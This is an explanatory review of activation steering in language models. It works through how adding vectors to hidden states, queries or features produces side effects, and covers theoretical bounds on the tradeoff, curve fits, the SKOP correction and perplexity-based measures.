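# Measuring the side effects of steering a language model's internal representations

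## How steering works and what counts as a side effect

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. It alters the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each piece of text, usually by adding a fixed vector to them, and leaves the weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged. A few hundred examples of a behaviour, or sometimes a single pair, are enough to build the vector, and an operator can turn the effect up, down or off. Researchers have used steering to make models much more likely to talk about weddings, more truthful, and more or less inclined to refuse requests.

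Steering a model usually changes more than the intended behavior. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that becomes more concise but also seems less expert. Scores on unrelated tests and the fluency of the text can also rise or fall.

### From tokens to probabilities

Almost all the models in this literature are decoder-only transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. This list is the token's hidden state (or activation), and most of the model's remaining computation updates it. In Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta often used in steering research, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

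Each layer makes two updates. Attention brings in information from other tokens. Then a small neural network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. Neither overwrites the hidden state; both add to it. For the token at position i, and leaving out some rescaling, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the layer as:

h_i ← h_i + Attention(h_1, …, h_i)

h_i ← h_i + MLP(h_i)

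Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Attention happens in many parallel units, called heads. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. All three are vectors, shorter than the hidden states, and come from multiplying hidden states by learned matrices. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Later tokens do not affect this output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The hidden state at "bar" cannot yet reflect which kind of bar it is, because the words that show this come later. A steering change at one token can therefore affect every later token but no earlier one.

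After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by one more matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into next-token probabilities. The software picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### Adding a vector

The basic intervention takes the hidden state h at some layer and replaces it with

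h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. The rest of the model then runs as usual. But every later attention head and MLP takes its input from the residual stream, so all of them work from the shifted value, including those that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question.

The vector v is usually a difference of means. To compute it, researchers collect hidden states from texts that show the behaviour and from texts that lack it, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first.

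Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Two texts with the behaviour give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two without it give (1, 2) and (1, 4). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 3), so v = (3, −1). If a new token has hidden state (2, 2), steering at α = 1 moves that state to (5, 1). Steering at α = −1 moves it to (−1, 3), which should weaken the behaviour. Steering also changes the second number, so if the model uses that number for something else, such as the formality of the text, the formality changes too. At α = 3 the hidden state becomes (11, −1), which is far from all four examples, and there is little reason to expect the later layers to produce sensible output from it.

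In practice, the groups of prompts are larger and more carefully matched. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wrote each multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer letter that fits the behaviour and once with the other letter. They averaged the difference between the hidden states at the answer letter over hundreds of pairs. Because the two prompts in a pair differ by only one token, most of what is unrelated to the behaviour should cancel out.

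The choice of direction matters a lot. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) compared several directions on LLaMA-7B using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They tuned the steering strength (α) separately for each direction and scored answers for being both truthful and informative. The unsteered model scored 30.5%. Steering with a random direction (α = 20) raised the score to 31.2%, with the weights of a trained classifier (α = 15) to 34.8%, and with the difference of means (α = 20) to 42.3%. The difference of means is now the most common kind of steering vector, according to Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) in *DISCO*.

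### Neurons, features and queries

Steering can target individual components of a model instead of the whole hidden state. Li and colleagues shifted only the outputs of selected attention heads. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) changed single neurons, meaning individual outputs of the activation function inside the MLP. They picked neurons that respond to only a few languages and replaced their values with high ones recorded earlier on text in the target language.

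Another way to steer a model is with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction d. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, adds that direction to the hidden state, so that h′ = h + αd. Jørgensen and Hansen instead clamp the feature to a chosen value and rebuild the hidden state using that value.

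The third variant shifts attention queries, and its side effects are unusually easy to trace. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adds a vector r to a head's query with strength λ. This changes the attention score for token j by λ(r · k_j)/√d′, where k_j is the token's key and d′ is the query's dimension. The softmax would cancel a shift that was equal for all tokens, so steering can act only by raising some tokens' scores relative to others. In contexts of about 250 tokens, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention, and that steering often moved attention from these tokens to less informative ones. This is a problem when the model has to retrieve a fact from its prompt or follow a chain of reasoning. Side effects are harder to trace when a vector is added to the residual stream, because this changes queries, keys, values and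 MLP outputs all at once.

### Layer, position and strength

Steering a model requires choosing a layer, the tokens to act on and a strength. These choices can determine whether a given vector is harmless or severely damaging.

Most people choose which layer to steer by running a sweep. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with multipliers of −1 and 1 and found the largest effects around layer 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. They noted that using the same multipliers at every layer could have skewed the comparison, because different layers may work best at different strengths.

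The choice of which tokens to steer makes a large difference. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the maximum strengths its experiments used for difference-of-means vectors, chosen with output corruption in mind. For a model from Gemma, Google's open-weight family, the maximum was 3 when the vector was added to all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, 50 for the last prompt token alone, and 50 for all output tokens. For a LLaMA model, the corresponding values were 3, 5, 80 and 80. This suggests that steering corrupts the output more easily when it covers the whole prompt. Zhu and Zhu steered only a short span starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering even one token often kept much of the control that comes from steering throughout, and it preserved more of the model's general ability.

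The most obvious setting to adjust is the steering strength, α. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that when Gemma-2 2B is steered at every token, against toxicity or towards fear or sadness, the intended effect levels off as α rises. The side effects, repetition and worse next-token prediction, increase sharply past the chosen setting.

Values of α from different papers are not comparable. Li and colleagues measure α in standard deviations of the activations and settle on 15, Panickssery and colleagues mostly use 1 and −1, and Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features at values from 100 to 575. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, proposes a common scale, relative strength, which is the length of the added vector αv divided by the typical length of an unsteered hidden state at that layer. If the added vector has length 6 and hidden states there typically have length 60, the relative strength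 is 0.1, whatever the reported value of α.

### Target effect and side effect

The definitions are short. Take any measurement of the model, and run it with and without steering on the same inputs. The signed difference is

Δ = (score of the steered model) − (score of the unsteered model)

The target effect is Δ on whatever the intervention is meant to change, and a side effect is Δ on anything else. A positive Δ means that performance improved if the metric is accuracy, but worsened if it is an error measure.

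Studies differ on what "anything else" covers. Ong and colleagues count only effects on behaviours other than the one being steered, which they call cross-effects. They call the effect on the steered behaviour the self-effect. Raj measures accuracy on benchmark questions, and Duan counts how many other autoencoder features change inside the model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate preference from utility. Suppose a model is prompted to write a restaurant review and the vector is meant to make it positive. Preference is how strongly the model tends towards praise, and utility is whether the result is a readable restaurant review. A string of happy words with stray symbols would score well on preference and badly on utility.

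By definition, a side effect doesn't have to be harmful. Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B towards truthfulness and then, with the settings they had learned from TruthfulQA, tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Accuracy rose from 35.71% to 40.16%, a Δ of +4.45 points. They suspect that MMLU gained so much because its questions resemble those in TruthfulQA, which would mean the gain was partly due to format. The method also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability the model gives each token, from 2.16 to 2.48. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports broader gains from a method that rotates hidden states instead of adding to them, with benchmark scores under steering often exceeding those of the unsteered model.

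Whether a change is a target or a side effect depends on what the experimenter was trying to do. Li and colleagues were trying to raise the TruthfulQA score, so the higher score was their target. Panickssery and colleagues also recorded a small rise on TruthfulQA, but they were subtracting a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, so the rise was a welcome side effect.

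### The early papers

Earlier researchers had mostly used gradient descent to find steering vectors, with a separate search for each one. In 2023 several groups showed that subtracting one set of activations from another was enough, and they were mainly concerned with whether the method worked.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced Activation Addition, which makes a steering vector by subtracting the hidden states of one prompt from those of another, such as "Love" minus "Hate". Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. The vector made a negligible difference to performance on ConceptNet, a set of nearly 30,000 fill-in-the-fact sentences, and hardly affected prediction of unrelated text.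 Side effects appear larger in the sentiment experiments, where steering the OPT model to continue positive film reviews negatively raised its disfluency score (lower is better) from 8.95 to 24.2. They still described the method as preserving performance on off-target tasks, and acknowledged that they had not examined reasoning.

Li and colleagues tracked cross-entropy and KL divergence, a measure of how far next-token probabilities have moved, and used both to help set the steering strength. Panickssery and colleagues ran a short MMLU check on Llama 2 13B Chat, with ten questions per subject, two answer options each, and vectors at layer 14. They concluded that steering had no significant effect. The unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the vector (α = −1) lowered this for six of the seven behaviours, to 0.57 for hallucination, while adding it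 (α = 1) raised it slightly for five. Some of this may be noise because the sample is so small, but the changes are more one-sided than would be expected if steering had no effect.

In 2024, steering studies were urged to report degradation alongside success. Practice has been slow to change. Raj wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations emphasise whether a direction shifts the target behaviour, often testing only a few steering strengths.

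## Theory of how the cost grows with steering strength

Testing a model at three or four steering strengths gives three or four points on a curve of side effects against strength. Estimating the side effects between or beyond those points requires some idea of the curve's shape. Since 2024, several papers have tried to derive that shape from how a transformer computes its output. Their main prediction is that the side effects of weak steering are small compared with its intended effect, but catch up as steering gets stronger.

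### A gain that starts out linear

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit result. It proves one theorem about the target behaviour and another about answers to unrelated questions.

Wolf and colleagues add a vector of length r, the steering strength, to the hidden state at each of several layers. Their proofs depend only on the total change in the final hidden state, which the model turns into scores for tokens. They assume that this change has length gr, where g is a constant, so doubling the steering strength moves the final hidden state twice as far.

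For the target behaviour, each possible answer is either aligned, such as refusing a harmful request, or misaligned. B is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. The theory assumes linear separability, which here means that for each unit that steering moves the final hidden state, the score of every aligned answer rises by at least m more than the score of any misaligned answer.

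A softmax makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Steering at strength r therefore shrinks the ratio of misaligned to aligned probability by a factor of at least e^(mgr). Writing B in terms of that ratio gives the first theorem:

B(r) ≥ tanh(½mgr + artanh B₀)

B₀ is the unsteered model's score, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and is nearly straight in the middle. The published theorem has mg where the proof ends with ½mg. This slip doesn't change the curve's shape, but it matters when checking the constants.

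As an invented example, suppose the unsteered model gives a misaligned answer 75% of the time, so B₀ = −0.5, and mg = 1. At strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the bound is −0.05, 0.42, 0.74 and 0.90. It rises by about 0.46 in each of the first two steps and by less in the later ones, because B cannot exceed 1. A model that almost never behaves as desired starts on the flat lower part of the S-shaped curve. If it gives an aligned answer only once in 200 attempts, the bound doesn't reach zero until r is about 5.3.

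### A cost that starts out quadratic

When a question is unrelated to the steered behaviour, there is no obvious reason for the vector to favour the right answer over the wrong ones. Wolf and colleagues therefore assume that steering shifts the scores of the leading candidate answers at random. These shifts don't quite cancel out over many questions.

When steering is equally likely to raise or lower the score of the right answer, a confident model loses more probability from a downward shift than it gains from an upward one. For small shifts, the average loss grows roughly with the square of the shift. In an invented example, a question has two possible answers, and the unsteered model gives the right one a probability of 0.8. Steering moves the score of the right answer, relative to the wrong one, by 0.5 up or down with equal chance. The probability becomes 0.868 or 0.708, which averages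 0.788, a loss of 0.012. If the shift is 1, the probability becomes 0.916 or 0.595, which averages 0.756, a loss of 0.044, almost four times as large.

By the same arithmetic, the probability of a correct answer can change a lot in either direction on single questions while the average barely changes. Random shifts help on average when the model usually gets a question wrong. If the probability starts at 0.2, the same shifts raise it by an average of 0.012 and 0.044.

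The second theorem covers any number of answers. Steering will raise some wrong answers relative to the right one and lower others. Let a be the share of the wrong answers' original probability that belongs to the smaller of these two groups, so that a is at most 0.5. Then

P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + a(1 − P₀)(1 + ½c²r²)]

where P₀ is the unsteered model's probability of answering correctly and c measures how fast the random shifts grow with strength. Near zero the right-hand side falls with the square of r. At large r it shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/r².

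The bound is a loose limit on the damage from weak steering. At r = 0 it lies above P₀, and it drops below P₀ only once r exceeds about 1.4/c, or later if a is smaller than 0.5. Wolf and colleagues fitted the formula to their data and obtained values of c from 0.33 to 0.66, for which the steering strength must reach at least 4.3 and 2.1 respectively before the bound drops below P₀. At lower strengths, the theorem is consistent with no loss in performance, or even an improvement. The bound is more informative for questions that the unsteered model almost always answers correctly, because P₀ is then close to 1 and the bound can exceed it only slightly.

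The bound also holds only with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of leading candidates. In the remaining cases, steering moves every wrong answer the same way relative to the right one. For questions with four options, T is 4, so the bound covers only half of the cases. Wolf and colleagues deal with the rest by averaging over a whole dataset. They show that as steering strength keeps rising, the average probability of a correct answer ends up no higher than one in four, the same as guessing.

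### Checking the theorems on Llama

Wolf and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, with further runs on Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the base model away from harmful and racist answers, and the chat model towards them. To get each vector, they took the differences between the hidden states of 128 pairs of contrasting statements and found the main axis along which those differences varied.

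A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive in every Llama 2 case. At that strength, the probability of correct answers in three MMLU subjects (international law, medical genetics and high school computer science) had not dropped much, but stronger steering pushed it towards 25%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama 2 13B chat did best near zero strength and worse as steering grew stronger in either direction. This result is relevant to longer answers, since programs contain many tokens and the theorems in their simplest form cover single-token answers.

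The smooth rise in the harmful-request test comes partly from averaging. The model always generated its most probable token, so on any one request it switched from refusing to complying at a particular strength. The switch happened at different strengths for different requests, so the average over 100 of them rose gradually.

The measured curves have the predicted shapes, but Wolf and colleagues chose the constants to fit those same curves. They also estimated the constants separately, from changes in the model's internal scores, which is a harder test. For the cost, the two methods roughly agree, with c at 0.33 to 0.66 from the fit and 0.1 to 0.4 from the direct estimate. For the target behaviour, the fitted constant was 0.5 to 3 and the direct estimate was 0.1 to 0.4. Restoring the missing ½ doubles that gap. Wolf and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the direct estimate covering the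 whole range of strengths, when most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrow part of it. A lower bound can be far below the true value and still be valid, but this one would have predicted the behaviour poorly.

The assumption of random noise held up fairly well. Among the ten most probable tokens for MMLU questions, the shifts relative to the right answer had a roughly bell-shaped distribution whose spread grew in proportion to r. The evidence for separability is weaker, because Wolf and colleagues checked that the centres of the two groups of answers moved apart, not that every aligned answer gained on every misaligned one. They also prove a version of the first theorem that allows a few exceptions, but it holds only up to a limited steering strength.

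Side effects can also fail to grow quadratically if the noise is not random. A vector that happens to favour one kind of answer, such as "yes", will systematically push against the right answer on some questions. The loss on those questions then grows linearly at first, so there is no range of low steering strengths where the harm is negligible.

### Finding the best strength

If the benefit of steering grows linearly with the strength r and the cost grows quadratically, there is a best strength. For example, if the benefit is 0.4r and the cost is 0.1r² (invented numbers), the benefit minus the cost is greatest at r = 2.

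| Strength r | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

Doubling r from 1 to 2 doubles the benefit and quadruples the harm. The net gain peaks at r = 2 and falls to zero at r = 4, beyond which the harm exceeds the benefit.

Subtracting the cost from the benefit gives them equal weight, but the operator can choose a different weighting. Doubling the weight on the cost changes its term to 0.2r² and lowers the best strength from 2 to 1. The straight line and the parabola also become poor approximations at higher strengths, because the behaviour score cannot exceed 1 and accuracy levels off near chance.

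### Separating preference from utility

Xu and colleagues arrive at a similar curve from a different starting point. They take two opposite answers to the same prompt, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review, and look at the probabilities P₊ and P₋ that the model gives to each. They assume that each probability is a product of two factors:

P₊ = U · p

P₋ = U · (1 − p)

U is the probability of doing the task properly, and p is the probability of leaning towards the target concept. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels U, and adding them cancels p. This gives two measures, both in log-odds, where zero stands for an even chance:

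preference = log(p / (1 − p)) = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log(U / (1 − U)), with U = P₊ + P₋

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the unsteered model gives the favourable review a probability of 0.02 and the unfavourable one 0.06. Preference is log(1/3), or −1.10, and their sum U is 0.08, which makes utility −2.44. After steering, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01. Preference has risen to +1.10, but U has halved to 0.04 and utility has dropped to −3.18. The ratio of the two probabilities doesn't show this drop in utility.

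The method uses only the probabilities of two prepared texts, so it needs no judge model. But if steering leads the model to write a third review that is just as good, U falls even though the model is no less competent. The factorisation also assumes that utility and preference are independent for a given prompt, so that both answers share the same U. If a model wrote praise more fluently than complaints, this assumption would fail, and the method would count the difference in fluency as preference.

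Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility on Gemma-2-9B-IT, steered at layer 20, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, steered at layer 14. The tasks covered psychopathic traits, power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. As steering strength increased, preference rose roughly linearly at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. The curves were similar when they changed the models' weights by a scaled amount instead of adding a vector, which suggests that the pattern is not unique to steering.

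### Leaving the familiar region

Xu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In training, the later layers learn to process the hidden states that ordinary text produces. These states occupy only a small part of the space of possible hidden states, and Xu and colleagues call that part the activation manifold. Steering moves a hidden state in a straight line, and moving it far enough takes it off the manifold, as in the earlier two-number example, where strong steering produced a state far from all four examples. The later layers decode states off the manifold less reliably.

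They describe this loss with a validity factor D, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the steering strength α:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−s)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the line meets the manifold, L sets how far the state can travel before the loss becomes serious, and s sets how steep the loss is. All three can differ between positive and negative steering. The two measures become

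utility = u · D(α) + constant

preference = (kα + b) · D(α) + constant

where k is large if the steering vector points along the model's preference direction, and b and u describe the unsteered state. The utility formula has no term like kα because Xu and colleagues assume that the vector has almost no component along the direction that carries utility. Steering can then damage utility only by pushing the hidden state off the manifold.

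Near α₀, D falls with the square of the distance, in line with the quadratic cost that Wolf and colleagues predict. The theories differ at high strength. In a made-up case with L = 4, s = 1, k = 1 and the other constants at zero, D is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 at strengths of 1, 2 and 4, and preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Increasing the strength past 2 therefore weakens the target effect as well as the utility. The bound in Wolf and colleagues' first theorem never decreases like this, because they assume that the final hidden state keeps moving in a useful direction. They assume this only for strengths that are not too large, so the two theories don't formally contradict each other.

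If α₀ is not zero, a small push in the right direction brings the hidden state closer to the manifold and raises utility. Xu and colleagues saw such small rises in some of their curves.

They report how well the formulas fit using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a curve that fits no better than a flat line at the data's mean, and negative for anything worse. For difference-of-means vectors, the average R² was 0.97 or 0.98 on both models, for preference and for utility. These values are high, but the formulas are flexible, with eight adjustable constants for utility and nine for preference, counting both sides of zero.

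Xu and colleagues also fitted the curves on one set of prompts and used them to predict results on another. With difference-of-means vectors on Gemma, the utility curves predicted well, with an R² of at least 0.97 on all three datasets. For the preference curves, R² was 0.99 on power-seeking, 0.75 on AxBench and −0.14 on psychopathy. On Qwen, the utility curve for psychopathy had an R² of only 0.37. So the shape of the curves is fairly dependable, but the fitted constants sometimes don't carry over to new prompts, even when the model, vector and task stay the same.

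The fits provide little evidence about the cause because they use only steering strengths and output probabilities, not measurements of how far the steered hidden states were from ordinary ones. Any process that damages the output more as strength rises could produce a similar hill-shaped curve.

The factorisation led to a training method, SPLIT, which rewards a vector for widening the gap between the two answers while keeping both probable. On AxBench, a judge model graded answers for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and Xu and colleagues combined the grades into a score out of 2. On Gemma, SPLIT vectors scored 1.65, compared with 1.56 for the next best kind of vector and 1.06 for the difference of means. On Qwen, SPLIT led the next best by only 0.01.

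### Attention on the wrong tokens

Unlike the previous two theories, Luo and colleagues' analysis identifies which of the model's computations goes wrong. It applies to query steering, which changes only the queries in the attention heads.

An attention score is a dot product, so adding λv to a query, where v is the steering vector and λ the strength, adds λ(v · k_j) / √d′ to the score for token j. To see the effect, compare the attention that tokens i and j receive. Under a softmax the ratio of their weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so steering multiplies that ratio by

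exp(λ v · (k_j − k_i) / √d′)

Whatever the two keys have in common cancels, so only their difference matters. If v is perpendicular to every difference between keys, steering that head has no effect.

In an invented example, one token holds a fact the model needs, and its attention score is 4 higher than that of each of ten filler tokens. It receives 85% of the attention. If steering narrows the gap by 2, its share falls to 42%. Twice the steering strength closes the gap, and the token receives 9%, the same as each filler token.

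Luo and colleagues call this attention rerouting. Large shifts of attention away from the most-attended tokens became more frequent as they raised λ, and the model's mistakes fit this explanation. For example, a model steered towards power-seeking wrote that a maths problem was missing the price of a pizza, although the prompt stated it.

Query steering acts only through the components of v that lie along the differences between keys, so removing all of them to prevent side effects would also remove the intended effect. Removing the directions that account for just 20% of the variation in the keys preserved benchmark performance but largely eliminated the gain in truthfulness.

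Their correction, SKOP, is more selective. They ran the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples and found, for each attention head, the smallest group of tokens that received 80% of the attention. They then removed from v the directions that separate the keys of those tokens from the keys of the other tokens. Steering can still move attention within either group. They applied the correction only to the 20% of heads where v was most likely to cause harmful shifts.

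The results below are for LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct. For each target behaviour, Luo and colleagues used the steering strength that had the largest effect on that behaviour, then averaged the benchmark scores across behaviours. ARC contains science questions, HellaSwag contains common-sense sentence completions, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

| | Unsteered | Query steering | With SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
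| ARC | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| TruthfulQA (a target) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |

SKOP recovers 96% of the loss on ARC and about 84% on each of the other two benchmarks, while barely reducing truthfulness. The 44-point recovery on GSM8K is too large to be noise, although differences of a few points could be, because the test used only 100 questions. The 4,000 calibration examples included GSM8K problems, which might have given SKOP an advantage on that benchmark. Luo and colleagues found comparable results with calibration sets from a single domain.

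Removing the suspected component brought most of the performance back, which is better evidence for a cause than a good curve fit. In separate tests on the high-risk heads, the part of the vector that SKOP keeps produced most of the target effect, and the part it removes produced most of the damage.

Retrieval from long prompts should be especially vulnerable, since the model has to find one relevant sentence among thousands of tokens. Luo and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and steered the same model to put its answers in quotation marks. At 1,000 tokens, retrieval was almost perfect with or without SKOP. At 16,000 tokens, the model found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering, and 88.2% with SKOP. The target effect also weakened at that length, with ordinary steering producing quotation marks in 36.4% of answers, compared with 71.6% for SKOP.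 The experiment covers only one model and one formatting task.

The formula for the added score does not apply to steering in the residual stream, where most steering takes place. Even for query steering, it describes only one head at a time. Once an early head's output changes, later layers compute queries and keys from different hidden states.

### One vector, four tasks

Much of this theory relies on the idea that a steering vector has one meaning, which becomes clearer as the strength rises. This idea is part of the linear representation hypothesis, the view that models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reports two experiments from November 2026 that contradict this idea.

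In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths, and only for that task. One of the tasks is to write responses with a negative sentiment. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that steer for different tasks, and their sum steers for a third task unrelated to either.

Under Wolf and colleagues' first theorem, a behaviour that steering has switched on should stay on as the strength rises. In Hewitt's experiment, the first behaviour switches off and another replaces it, so the change in the final hidden state must stop favouring the first task's answers at some strength. Xu and colleagues' curve can describe a behaviour fading at high strength, but not a new one appearing.

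One could object that Hewitt searched for these vectors, and that a difference-of-means vector would not behave so strangely. Hewitt anticipates this, arguing that averages of hidden states are odd objects too and that trained vectors steer better, so anyone who wants to exclude trained vectors as unnatural should define "natural". That is a fair challenge, but the objection still has some force. The experiment proves that such vectors exist but doesn't show how often people find them without looking for them, and the difference-of-means vectors that Xu and colleagues tested gave smooth, ordinary curves. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear but argues against relying on it.

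Other evidence suggests that a steering vector can work without representing its intended concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts on Gemma-2-2B-IT into the features of a sparse autoencoder. If a vector encodes its concept, the matching feature should be prominent in it. For all four steering methods at all five layers, that feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. The autoencoder may partly explain this result, since it may have no clean feature for some concepts.

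Side effects measured at one steering strength are therefore weak evidence about side effects at another. Similarly, two vectors that are harmless individually may be harmful when combined.

### What has to be measured

Even where the linearity assumption holds, the theory predicts how the cost grows with steering strength but not how large it is. Within the range of c that Wolf and colleagues fitted, doubling c from 0.33 to 0.66 quadruples the quadratic term at the same strength. They had to measure the steered model to find c.

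The theorems also do not predict which tasks steering will harm most, because their constants depend on the question as well as the model. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, ordinary query steering with the same vectors and strengths reduced LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct's score by 48% on ARC and 70% on GSM8K.

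## Perplexity and other likelihood measures

A quick way to measure how much steering has changed a model is to look at the probabilities it gives to text, which requires no exam questions or judge model. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) call perplexity the de facto standard check on fluency in steering studies, although their results suggest it is a poor one.

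### Cross-entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

For a text of T tokens, x_1 to x_T, let p be the probability that the model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. Cross-entropy H and its exponential, perplexity, are then:

H = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

perplexity = exp(H)

Cross-entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A perplexity of 8 means the model predicts the text about as well as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a model reaches only if it assigns probability 1 to every token in the text.

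Adding a given amount to cross-entropy multiplies perplexity by the same factor, whatever the starting point. If steering raises cross-entropy from 2.00 to 2.10 nats per token, perplexity rises by about 10.5%, from 7.39 to 8.17. Changes in cross-entropy can therefore look deceptively small. Li and colleagues measured a rise on web text from 2.16 to 2.48 nats, which is a 38% increase in perplexity.

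KL divergence compares two full sets of next-token probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which token actually comes next. If p is the unsteered model's distribution at some position and q is the steered model's, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

### Two measurements with the same name

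Papers use "perplexity" for two different measurements. In one, the steered model scores a fixed text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles, and researchers compare its score with the unsteered model's. This detects a general loss of predictive ability. But it doesn't show how mistakes build up when the steered model writes its own answers, where one bad token can spoil everything after it, because the model predicts each token from the fixed text rather than from its own earlier output.

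In the other measurement, the steered model writes the text and an unsteered model scores it. The scorer may be the same model with steering turned off, or a separate one. Perplexity is high for garbled text but not for text whose faults are easy to predict, such as bland or repetitive writing.

The intervention should be off during scoring, because a steered model tends to assign high probability to its own output. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) scores answers with an unsteered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Mean perplexity was 2.27 for unsteered answers, 2.48 for ordinary steering, and 2.60 for a version designed to reduce spillover between values. GPT-4o rated their fluency at 4.16, 3.98 and 4.00 out of 5, respectively. Both measures suggest that steering slightly degrades the text. They rank the two kinds of steering differently, but the fluency gap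 of 0.02 is negligible.

The paper describes its perplexity as a negative log-likelihood and doesn't mention taking the exponential, so the size of the increase is unclear. Ordinary steering raised perplexity by 9% if the figures are true perplexities, or by 23% if they are cross-entropies.

### When cross-entropy has to rise

Suppose the fixed text is a sample from the unsteered model itself. At each position the next token then follows the distribution p, so the expected rise in cross-entropy is

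Σ p(x) [−log q(x)] − Σ p(x) [−log p(x)] = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x)) = KL(p‖q)

KL divergence is never negative, so no model predicts text sampled from p better on average than p does, and steering cannot be expected to improve the score on such text. The measured score could still fall by chance in a small sample, or because the software didn't sample faithfully from p, for example by excluding unlikely tokens.

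Human text follows a different distribution, r, so the expected change in cross-entropy becomes KL(r‖q) − KL(r‖p). This is negative whenever the steered model is closer to human writing than the unsteered one. In an invented example with two possible next tokens, the unsteered model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the steered model gives 0.7 and 0.3, and human writers use them 60% and 40% of the time. Steering lowers perplexity on the human text from 2.18 to 2.00, which is a real improvement because the unsteered model was overconfident. On text sampled from the unsteered model, the same steering would raise cross-entropy by 0.026 nats.

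Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove a related result for a simplified model steered with a difference of means. They assume that the model has learned its training data perfectly, which makes p and r the same. For small α, the rise in cross-entropy is then approximately

½ α² × (average over contexts of the variance of M)

M(x) is the log of how much more probable token x is after texts that show the concept than after texts that don't, averaged over the texts used to build the steering vector. Steering raises or lowers each token's score in proportion to its M. If every plausible next token has the same M, the softmax cancels the shift and steering has no side effect in that context. The side effect is large where M differs widely among the plausible tokens.

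Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance, but this assumes perfect learning. Without that assumption, the formula has an extra term equal to α times the amount by which the average M under the model's predictions exceeds the average M in the real text. If the model assigns too little probability to the tokens that steering promotes, this term is negative and cross-entropy falls at first.

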